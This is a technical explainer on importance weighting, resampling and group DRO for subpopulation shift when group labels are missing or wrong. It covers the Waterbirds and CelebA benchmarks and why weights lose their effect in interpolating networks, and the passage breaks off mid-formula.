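# Importance weighting for subpopulation shift when group labels are missing or wrong

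## Groups, shifting proportions and missing labels

Subpopulation shift occurs when the proportions of groups in the data change between a machine-learning model's training and its deployment. A model trained on few examples of a group often does badly on that group, and its overall error grows as the group becomes more common. Importance weighting, a classic remedy, multiplies the loss on each training example (a measure of the model's error on that example) by a factor that is larger for rare groups. Doing this directly requires knowing which group each example belongs to, but group labels are often missing or wrong.

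The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. The researchers cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. A model can therefore classify most of the training images correctly from the background alone, but it will then fail on images such as a pelican in a forest. The group counts below are from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the last column is simple arithmetic for an imaginary classifier that uses only the background.

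| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |

The imaginary classifier is right on 95% of the training images and half of the test images. The two columns differ only in how often each pairing of bird and background occurs.

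### Shift as a change of mixture

A group, or subpopulation, is a subset of the data, usually the examples that share both a class label (what the model must predict) and one other attribute, such as the background. The group label is the record of which group an example belongs to. Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples inside group $g$, and $\pi_g$ for that group's share of the training data. The training distribution is then a mixture:

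$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \pi_g P_g, \qquad \pi_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \pi_g = 1.$$

Under subpopulation shift, the group shares $\pi_g$ change at deployment, but each $P_g$ stays the same. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) formulate the problem this way in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*.

Subpopulation shift is easy to confuse with covariate shift and class imbalance. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each class given the input fixed. Subpopulation shift instead leaves the distribution inside each group fixed. Class imbalance is a skew in class proportions, which makes it the special case where the class label alone defines the group.

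The definition also excludes groups that are entirely new. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) require every group in the test data to occur in training too. They call the problem domain generalisation when test groups are new. In one of their examples, a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from some hospitals has to work at another. This distinction matters for weighting because no weight can raise the influence of a group with no training examples. Waterbirds has versions of both kinds. *AIM* (2025) describes a second version in common use, in which every training bird appears on its matching background, so two of the four groups have no training examples to upweight.

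Skewed groups can do harm in more than one way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat an input $x$ as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which carry the class, together with an attribute $a$, and apply Bayes' theorem:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

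Yang and colleagues take the first factor to be stable between training and deployment. The last factor favours whichever class is common. A spurious attribute acts through the middle factor. Such an attribute is a feature, like the background behind a bird, that predicts the class in most of the training data but not in every group. It inflates the model's confidence in training, and the extra confidence is unjustified at deployment. The middle factor can also go wrong because some value of the attribute is rare in every class, a problem they call attribute imbalance.

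### Average accuracy and the worst group

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples. Sorting the examples by group shows what that average contains:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) = \sum_g \pi_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$. On Waterbirds, a given improvement on landbirds on land lowers the total more than sixty times as much as the same improvement on waterbirds on land. If the model has to trade one against the other, the rare group loses.

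The effect on real networks is large. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy on the Waterbirds test set but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. In 2025, Qiao and colleagues listed ERM at 98.1% average and 74.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and at 95.3% and 46.9% on CelebA. Published worst-group figures for ERM differ by ten points or more from paper to paper. Both papers use ResNet-50 for images, so their results don't show whether the gap persists in newer and much larger networks.

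Worst-group accuracy, the lower number in each of these pairs, is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Researchers prefer it to the average because it holds for deployments nobody has foreseen. Let $A_g$ be the accuracy on group $g$, and suppose that deployment mixes the same groups in any shares $q_g$ at all. Overall accuracy is then

$$A(q) = \sum_g q_g A_g \;\ge\; \Big(\min_g A_g\Big)\sum_g q_g = \min_g A_g.$$

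A model's overall accuracy is the average of its group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the deployment data. It cannot fall below the lowest group accuracy, and it falls that low only when deployment consists entirely of groups with that accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues make the equivalent argument for losses. Expected loss is linear in the shares, so it reaches its maximum when a single group has the whole share. The worst case over infinitely many possible mixtures can therefore be found by comparing the losses of the individual groups.

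The bound depends on the mixture definition, and it is no longer guaranteed if the data within a group change (for example, if waterbirds appear in a desert) or if the list of groups omits one that matters. It also applies to true accuracies, while papers report estimates. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so each one changes that group's measured accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set to have enough rare cases to measure, then computed "average" accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data.

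### The benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds, much of the evidence in this field comes from three datasets. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether a person is blond, and the misleading attribute is gender. The 162,770 training images consist of 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. Some 98% of the men are not blond, so a model can classify nearly all of them correctly from gender alone. Gender is much less informative for women, about a quarter of whom are blond.

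In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The misleading attribute is a negation word in the second sentence, which is disproportionately common in contradictions because of how crowd workers produced the data. Of the 14,671 training pairs with such a word, 11,158 are contradictions. Entailments with a negation word are the rarest of the six groups, with 1,521 pairs out of 206,175.

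CivilComments is a dataset for predicting whether an online comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether the comment mentions any of eight demographic identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White). Crossing identities with classes gives 16 groups. Some comments belong to several groups, such as a comment about Muslim women, and comments that mention none of the identities belong to no group. The shares therefore do not sum to one as the mixture definition requires, and the worst-group bound covers only mixtures of the 16 groups. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the smallest group has 1,003 of the 148,304 training comments. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, present the mention of an identity as spuriously correlated with toxicity, but Qiao and colleagues see no obvious spurious correlation, only extreme imbalance among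 the groups.

Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation combined with class imbalance, MultiNLI as attribute imbalance, and CivilComments as both attribute and class imbalance. A method's success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on CivilComments.

Colored MNIST is a toy dataset by comparison. Researchers divide handwritten digits into two classes and tint them so that colour predicts the class in training but not in testing. In the simplified variant that Qiao and colleagues use, the model separates the digits 0 to 2, mostly red, from the digits 3 to 5, mostly green. The rare groups, green 0 to 2 and red 3 to 5, make up about a tenth of the 10,000 training images and half of the test images. The dataset is useful because the experimenter sets the strength of the correlation exactly and knows every group label.

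### Why group labels are missing or wrong

Outside such constructions, someone has to supply the labels, and the most obvious obstacle is cost. For CivilComments, as Liu and colleagues point out, an annotator has to mark every demographic identity each comment mentions, as well as judge whether the comment is toxic. The law can also be an obstacle. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts the processing of data on ethnic origin, religion and health, which are among the attributes a developer would most want to use to check a model.

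Attributes that nobody thought to record are even harder to handle. Image classifiers pick up textures and erroneous markings as well as backgrounds, and a dataset's designers have little reason to list a stray marking as an attribute until a model has relied on it. A related attribute can sometimes stand in for the missing one. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues hid the gender label in CelebA and supplied "wearing lipstick" instead, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. They then trained with group DRO, a method that keeps raising the weight of whichever labelled groups have the highest loss. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM. The result is encouraging, but lipstick is a close proxy for gender, and the experimenters knew which attribute was missing.

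Existing group labels can be wrong because an example is ambiguous. Qiao and colleagues found a waterbird image in the Waterbirds dataset whose background blends land and water, and they argue that it belongs in the minority group, contrary to its recorded label. Automatic labelling rules can also be incomplete. Sagawa and colleagues count a MultiNLI sentence as negated only if it contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so *Mind the GAP* gives a sentence containing "can't" as its example of a contradiction without negation.

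Annotators can also record the wrong group, which is called group-label noise, or the wrong class, which is called class-label noise. Because the class is part of the group's definition, a class-label error also puts the example in the wrong group. If annotators mislabelled 2% of the landbirds on land as waterbirds, about 70 landbirds would be added to the group of waterbirds on land, which has 56 true members.

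### Levels of access

Methods assume different levels of access to group labels, and their scores are comparable only when that level is the same. With full access, every training and validation example has a group label. Validation examples are held back from training and used to choose settings, such as when to stop. With validation-only access, the training set has only class labels, while the validation set has both class and group labels. With no access, neither set has group labels, and methods designed for groups treat each class as a group. Yang and colleagues ran their benchmark at all three levels. They did not test a fourth condition, in which some group labels are wrong, though they acknowledge that real data may contain mislabelled attributes and classes.

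When only the validation set has group labels, methods use those labels in two different ways. Liu and colleagues use them only to tune their method. Qiao and colleagues also use them in training. They split the validation set in two, using one half to guide the weights on training examples that have no group labels and the other half for tuning.

The labelled validation set, which Liu and colleagues describe as small, is a quarter of the size of the training set in Waterbirds (1,199 images to 4,795) and 40% of its size in MultiNLI (82,462 pairs to 206,175). The Waterbirds validation set is also balanced across backgrounds, so it contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues warned in 2019 that tuning would probably be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data. A team that labels a random sample of its own data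 will get a validation set with that skew, and at the training proportions of Waterbirds, 300 labels would include only three or four waterbirds on land.

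## How group labels become weights

Ordinary training gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the training data. Importance weighting replaces that share with the group's share of a target mixture, which may be the expected deployment data or simply a balanced set. Let $q_g$ be the target share of group $g$, and $\pi_g$ its training share as before. The importance weight is the ratio of the two:

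$$w_g = \frac{q_g}{\pi_g}.$$

Write $g_i$ for the group of example $i$, and let $L_g(\theta)$ now stand for the expected loss on fresh examples from $P_g$. For any fixed model, the expected value of the weighted training loss is the target loss:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)\right] &= \sum_g \pi_g \,\frac{q_g}{\pi_g}\, L_g(\theta) \\
&= \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).
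\end{aligned}$$

A rare group contributes few terms to the sum, and the weight makes up for exactly that shortage.

The same method works for any two distributions. As Kimura and Hino explain, you can estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample in proportion to the ratio of the two densities. For images or text, that ratio is usually very hard to estimate. Under subpopulation shift it is easy to estimate, because the density inside each group is the same in training and in the target, so it cancels and leaves one number per group.

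The derivation assumes, as the definition of subpopulation shift requires, that every target group occurs in training and that the distribution inside each group stays the same. If a target group were missing from training, $\pi_g$ would be 0 and its weight would be undefined. Counting the group labels gives $\pi_g$, and the label $g_i$ determines which weight example $i$ receives. An example with no group label therefore has no weight, and an example with the wrong label receives another group's weight.

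### The price in variance

For Waterbirds with a balanced target, $q_g = 1/4$ and each weight is $4{,}795/(4n_g)$, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$.

| Group | Training images | Weight $w_g$ | $q_g^2/\pi_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 1.63 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 5.35 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

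After weighting, the 56 waterbirds on land supply a quarter of the total loss. If a few of them happen to be odd photographs, the training procedure treats those oddities as important facts about waterbirds. Statisticians measure this cost with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_{g_i}\right)^2}{\sum_i w_{g_i}^2} = \frac{n}{\sum_g q_g^2/\pi_g}.$$

The last column of the table sums to about 7.35, so the effective sample size is 4,795 / 7.35, or about 652. If the losses of individual images vary equally in all four groups, the weighted average loss has the same variance as an unweighted average over about 652 images, which is more than seven times the variance of an unweighted average over the full training set. Waterbirds on land account for 73% of the weighted average's variance.

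By the same formula, adding 56 waterbirds on land would raise the effective sample size from 652 to about 1,026. Adding 3,498 landbirds on land, which would double the largest group, would raise it only to about 656.

### Upweighting, resampling and downsampling

Developers can apply the weights in several ways. Upweighting keeps every example and multiplies its loss by its weight. Resampling draws the examples for each training step with probability proportional to their weights, so that batches are balanced on average. Downsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains without weights. For a balanced target, these methods have the same expected loss up to a constant factor, but they differ in variance.

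Suppose training on Waterbirds uses batches of 32 images. With upweighting, about 69% of the batches contain no waterbird on land, and when one appears, the algorithm multiplies its gradient by 21. With resampling, each batch contains eight waterbirds on land on average, so the gradient steps are smoother. But those eight still come from the same 56 photographs, and each photograph appears about 21 times in 4,795 draws. Downsampling keeps 56 images per group and discards the other 95% of the data. Its effective sample size is the 224 images that remain, about a third of the figure for upweighting.

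Experiments from the early 2020s did not find downsampling to be the worst choice, though on that count it ought to be. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared resampling and downsampling, by class and by group, with ERM and group DRO. They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives mean worst-group accuracy on the test sets, in per cent.

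| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Class resampling | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Class downsampling | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Group resampling | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group downsampling | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

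Group downsampling and group resampling differ by at most 1.5 points on every dataset, about as much as results vary between runs. Downsampling was much faster, taking 5 minutes per epoch (one pass through the training data) against 33 for resampling. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to try it first. They add that it is less sensitive to the strength of regularisation (penalties and other methods that stop a model from fitting the training data too closely) and stays stable in long training runs.

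Balancing by class needs no group labels, but it removes less of the imbalance between groups. On Waterbirds, class downsampling would keep all 1,113 waterbirds and the same number of landbirds. About 56 of those landbirds would be on water, so the background would still predict the class 95% of the time. On CivilComments, class downsampling scored ten points below ERM, so discarding data hurt performance without removing much of the imbalance.

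Discarding data by group does so little harm for at least two reasons. First, weights can lose their effect once a large network fits every training example, whereas downsampling changes the training set itself. Second, a large group has more extreme examples, and some classifiers depend only on those. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses one such classifier, the support vector machine, which places a linear boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. The paper proves that cutting all groups to the same size lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. This result is for linear classifiers, so it offers at most a partial explanation for deep networks.

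### Group DRO, when the target is unknown

A balanced target is only a convention, and deployment data may look quite different. Group DRO avoids choosing $q_g$ in advance by training against the worst mixture:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Here $q$ ranges over all possible sets of shares, and the worst mixture, as before, is a single group. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It first multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's current loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one:

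$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\big(\eta_q L_g(\theta)\big)}{\sum_{h} q_{h} \exp\!\big(\eta_q L_{h}(\theta)\big)}.$$

It then takes a gradient step on the model using the new weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses from small batches. For example, two groups might start with equal weight and have losses of 1.0 and 0.2. With $\eta_q = 0.1$, each update multiplies the ratio of the harder group's weight to the easier group's by $e^{0.08}$, or about 1.08. If the losses stayed constant, the harder group would hold 69% of the weight after ten updates. But its loss should fall as its weight rises, so its weight should then grow more slowly.

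An earlier version of the algorithm put all the weight on the group with the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that with their gradual update, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). The losses of deep networks are not convex, so the evidence for those networks is experimental.

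In the convex case, Sagawa and colleagues show that there is always a set of fixed weights under which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. They give an example with two data points in which one model has a worst loss of 0.6, yet every choice of weights selects a different model with a worst loss of 1.0. This happens because, for any weighting, some model that does very well on one point and badly on the other has a lower average loss than the model that does moderately well on both.

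In practice, resampling and group DRO differed most on MultiNLI. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues resampled groups to equal frequency and obtained 64.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal sampling seems to have given the rarest group too much weight at the expense of groups that were harder to fit. The gap was small on Waterbirds, where resampling reached 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found group DRO more than eight points ahead on MultiNLI, with no clear advantage elsewhere.

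Group DRO can still overfit small groups. It sets weights from training losses alone, and on a group of 56 images the training loss can be much lower than the loss on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a margin of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. With $C = 2$, the margin is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the algorithm keeps giving the smaller group more weight after its training loss has fallen. Combined with strong regularisation, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

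A high loss can also mean that a group is inherently hard to predict. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three databases of hospital records, the largest covering 212,140 patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. They defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. Death in hospital was more common at ages 75 to 90 (4.1%) than at 30 to 45 (0.6%), and the model's loss generally rose with the frequency of the outcome, so a higher loss among the oldest patients did not show that the model fit them poorly. When they applied group DRO across age groups, predictions got worse, particularly for younger patients.

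With few exceptions, no method in that study, including balanced sampling, beat ordinary training on the whole dataset for any group. Unlike the groups in Waterbirds, these depend on a patient attribute alone, and the researchers had not built in a misleading correlation. When ordinary training leaves little bias to correct, weighting mostly adds variance. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that real improvement may require collecting data that increase the effective sample size or reduce the noise in the prediction problem.

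### Why the exact ratio can be the wrong weight

The ratio $q_g/\pi_g$ gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss, but the purpose of training is to find a good model, and with limited data a slightly biased estimate may lead to a better one. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, work this out for a linear regression with two groups. The groups share the same slopes on $d$ features but have different intercepts, $a_1$ and $a_0$. Group 1 makes up a share $\pi$ of the $n$ training examples and $q$ of the target, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the weights make group 1 count as if its share were $p$. The expected squared error on the target, apart from the unavoidable noise, is then approximately

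$$\underbrace{\big[q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2\big](a_1-a_0)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\left[\frac{p^2}{\pi} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-\pi}\right]\frac{d+1}{n}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The bracket in the variance term is $n/n_{\text{eff}}$ again. Bias is lowest at $p = q$, the exact ratio, and variance is lowest at $p = \pi$, which means no weighting. The best choice lies between them:

$$p^* = \frac{q + \kappa\pi}{1+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n(a_1-a_0)^2\,\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

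For example, suppose group 1 is 90% of the training data and half of the target, with 1,000 examples, 89 features, and both $\sigma^2$ and $a_1 - a_0$ equal to 1. Then $\kappa = 1$ and $p^* = 0.7$. Weighting by the exact ratio gives an error of 0.50, the same as no weighting, while the compromise $p^*$ gives 0.42. With 10,000 examples, $p^*$ drops to about 0.54, close to the 0.5 that corresponds to the exact ratio.

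Simple formulas can also make the weights less extreme. Kimura and Hino describe two that statisticians developed for covariate shift. The first raises the ratio of target to training density to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Taking the square root on Waterbirds increases the effective sample size from 652 to about 3,176, but it reduces waterbirds on land from 25% of the weighted data to 6.6%. The second divides the target density by a blend of the target and training densities, with $\lambda$ setting the proportions. This caps the weights at 2 when the blend is equal. Both formulas require choosing $\lambda$.

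Holstege and colleagues instead learn the group weights from data. They set aside part of the training data, fit the model with the current weights, measure its loss on the held-out part using the exact ratios, and adjust the weights to reduce that loss. Because each adjustment requires refitting, they train the network once and refit only its final linear layer. For downsampling, they learn the fraction of each group to keep. The table shows mean worst-group accuracy over five runs, with each method's standard weights and then with learned ones. MultiNLI here is a smaller version with two classes, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

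| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 82.6 → 85.4 | 85.7 → 87.0 | 72.1 → 76.1 |
| Group downsampling | 81.9 → 85.5 | 87.6 → 83.3 | 73.1 → 74.2 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 → 88.5 | 85.3 → 89.7 | 75.7 → 76.4 |

The one decline, for downsampling on CelebA, occurred because the procedure minimised the average loss over equally weighted groups in that case rather than the worst group's loss. For upweighting on CelebA, the benefit was greatest when the researchers kept only about a tenth of the data, as expected from the variance argument. It was smaller at a twentieth, probably because the held-out set had become too small to guide the weights. Learning the weights makes better use of group labels but still requires one for every training and held-out example.

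### Side effects on false negatives

Weights can also redistribute errors between groups in ways that overall accuracy conceals. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a scheme that is common in work on algorithmic fairness. It applies to people in demographic groups $s$ with outcomes $y$, such as having a disease, and sets

$$w_{s,y} = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}.$$

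This weight is again the ratio of target share to training share. In the target, outcome and demographic group are independent, but the sizes of the demographic groups and the overall frequency of the outcome are the same as in the training data.

The researchers simulated data so that they knew every outcome was correct. Group A was either a fifth or half of the population. The outcome always occurred in 10% of group B, and was less common, equally common or more common in group A. For each of the six combinations, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people. They trained six kinds of classifier on 70% of each dataset, with and without the weights, and tested them on the rest.

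The harm was greatest when group A was the minority and had the higher frequency, 13.5%. In logistic regression, the weights raised that group's false negative rate, the proportion of true cases that the model misses, from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in false negative rates between the groups narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the increase in the minority's rate. When the group with the higher frequency was the majority, its false negative rate rose by only 2.0 points. Across all six classifiers, including neural networks and tree-based models, the minority's rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

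The pattern arises because weighting pulls the minority's predicted risk towards the outcome's overall frequency. The outcome occurs in 10.7% of the whole population and 13.5% of the minority, so a positive case in the minority gets a weight of 0.107/0.135, or 0.79, and a negative case gets slightly more than 1. Training with these weights lowers the minority's predicted risk. A small group contributes little to the overall frequency, so its own frequency tends to be further from it and its predicted risk tends to change more. If the minority has the lower frequency, weighting raises its predicted risk instead, and in the simulations its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points.

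Ionescu and colleagues note that the shift could correct a bias in real data if doctors had missed some of a group's cases, leaving the recorded frequency too low. Their simulations also made all other features independent of group membership, which is rarely true of patients. They did not test a target that balances all combinations of group and outcome, as the Waterbirds weights do. Such a target raises the frequency of the outcome to one half in both groups. The same reasoning suggests that a logistic regression with the usual threshold of 0.5 would then miss fewer cases in each group but produce more false alarms.

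## Why weights can have no effect in large networks

Importance weights change how a model trades off errors on one group against errors on another. In a large neural network there is often no such trade-off, because the network can fit every training example, including all 56 waterbirds on land. A model with that much capacity is called an interpolating model. As training drives its losses towards zero, the weight of 21 on each waterbird on land multiplies a loss that is almost zero. If the loss on every example were exactly zero, the model would minimise the weighted loss for any choice of weights.

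However, many models can fit the same training set perfectly, and they may behave very differently on new images. One might recognise the birds, while another uses the background and memorises the exceptions. Weights would still be useful if they steered training towards the first. An algorithm's tendency to reach one perfectly fitting model rather than another is called its implicit bias, and most of the theory on this problem concerns whether weights can change it.

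### Squared loss: one reachable solution

The proof is simplest for a linear model $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$ with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Gradient descent with weights $w_i$ makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(\theta \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Every step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change the multiples but not the inputs, so training can only reach points that differ from the starting point by a linear combination of $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of those points fits all the examples. Weighted training and ERM therefore end at the same point whenever both bring the training error to zero.

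*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for weights that may change during training, so the result covers group DRO as well as fixed importance weights. In a test on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

The result also extends to very wide, fully connected neural networks. With a suitable starting point and a small learning rate, such a network stays close to a linear model throughout training. As the width grows, the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' eventual predictions shrinks to zero for any test input. The theorem requires each example's weight to settle at a positive constant, so it does not cover schemes that end by discarding examples.

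### Logistic loss: the same boundary in the end

Classifiers usually train on logistic or cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero. Code the two classes as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let $m_i = y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i$ be the margin of example $i$, which is positive when the model classifies it correctly. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m_i})$, or roughly $e^{-m_i}$ when the margin is large. Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, the model can keep lowering its loss by scaling up $\theta$, so the margins grow without limit. A weight then acts as follows:

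$$w_i\,e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \log w_i)}.$$

Multiplying the loss by 21 is thus equivalent to subtracting about 3 from the margin, which has a large effect when margins are around 2 and very little when they are around 100.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on unweighted logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for why weights leave this boundary unchanged. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and extra copies in the same place do not move the nearest examples.

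A small example shows the process. Suppose a bird classifier has two features, one describing the bird (positive for landbirds) and one describing the background (positive for land). Of the training images, 95% are landbirds on land, all at the point $(1, 2)$, and 5% are waterbirds on land, all at $(-2, 1)$. The boundary passes through the origin, and training starts from $\theta = 0$. The two points are at right angles, so their margins grow independently. Let $v_g$ be group $g$'s share of the total weight, and $t$ the number of gradient steps multiplied by a small step size. Each margin then satisfies

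$$m_g + e^{m_g} = 1 + 5\,v_g\,t,$$

where 5 is the squared length of each point. After long training, $m_g$ is close to $\log(5 v_g t)$, and the difference between the two margins is close to the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. Without weighting, that difference approaches $\log 19$, or 2.94. With balanced weights it is zero throughout.

| Training time $t$ | Unweighted margin, landbirds | Unweighted margin, waterbirds | Angle between unweighted and balanced boundaries |
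|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.80 | 0.94 | 31° |
| 1,000 | 8.46 | 5.50 | 12° |
| 100,000 | 13.07 | 10.13 | 7° |
| 1,000,000,000 | 22.28 | 19.34 | 4° |

At $t = 10$ the unweighted classifier gives the background more influence than the bird. The balanced classifier points in the maximum-margin direction, $(3, 1)$, from the start, so it gives the bird three times as much influence as the background. The unweighted classifier slowly turns towards the same direction. To ignore the background, a classifier would need a waterbird margin twice as large as the landbird margin. Fixed weights cannot produce that ratio in the limit, because they only add a constant to the difference between the margins while both margins keep growing.

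### The effect in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether nonlinear networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the class, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

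The weights' effect faded slowly. BERT's predictions took more than 100 epochs to stabilise under the more extreme weights, whereas developers usually fine-tune this language model for three or four. The weights also had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the class labels, since the network could still fit the wrong labels. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions. These experiments used class weights, but the argument about vanishing losses applies equally to group weights.

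Larger models can do worse on minority groups than smaller ones, even when the weights are correct. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, weighting all four groups equally. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error had worst-group test errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regressions to varying numbers of random combinations of image features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, while no model that fitted all the training data did better than 42.4%.

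They attribute this to models' tendency to fit the data while memorising as few examples as possible. In their simulated data, an almost noiseless spurious feature points to the right class in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. The core feature is much noisier, so by a simple calculation even the best classifier using it alone would get about 16% wrong. A model therefore has to memorise about 300 examples if it relies on the spurious feature and about 480 if it relies on the core feature. When the researchers made the minority groups as large as the majority groups, increasing model size no longer hurt performance on the worst group.

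*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for ERM between dependence on a spurious feature and test loss, so using the feature can improve predictions on data with the same mixture as the training set.

### What the limit leaves out

These proofs describe where training ends if it continues indefinitely, and real training stops. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, show that weights can matter a good deal before then. For a linear classifier on separable data, they bound the distance between the current direction of the parameters and the maximum-margin direction by a constant times

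$$\frac{\log n + D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

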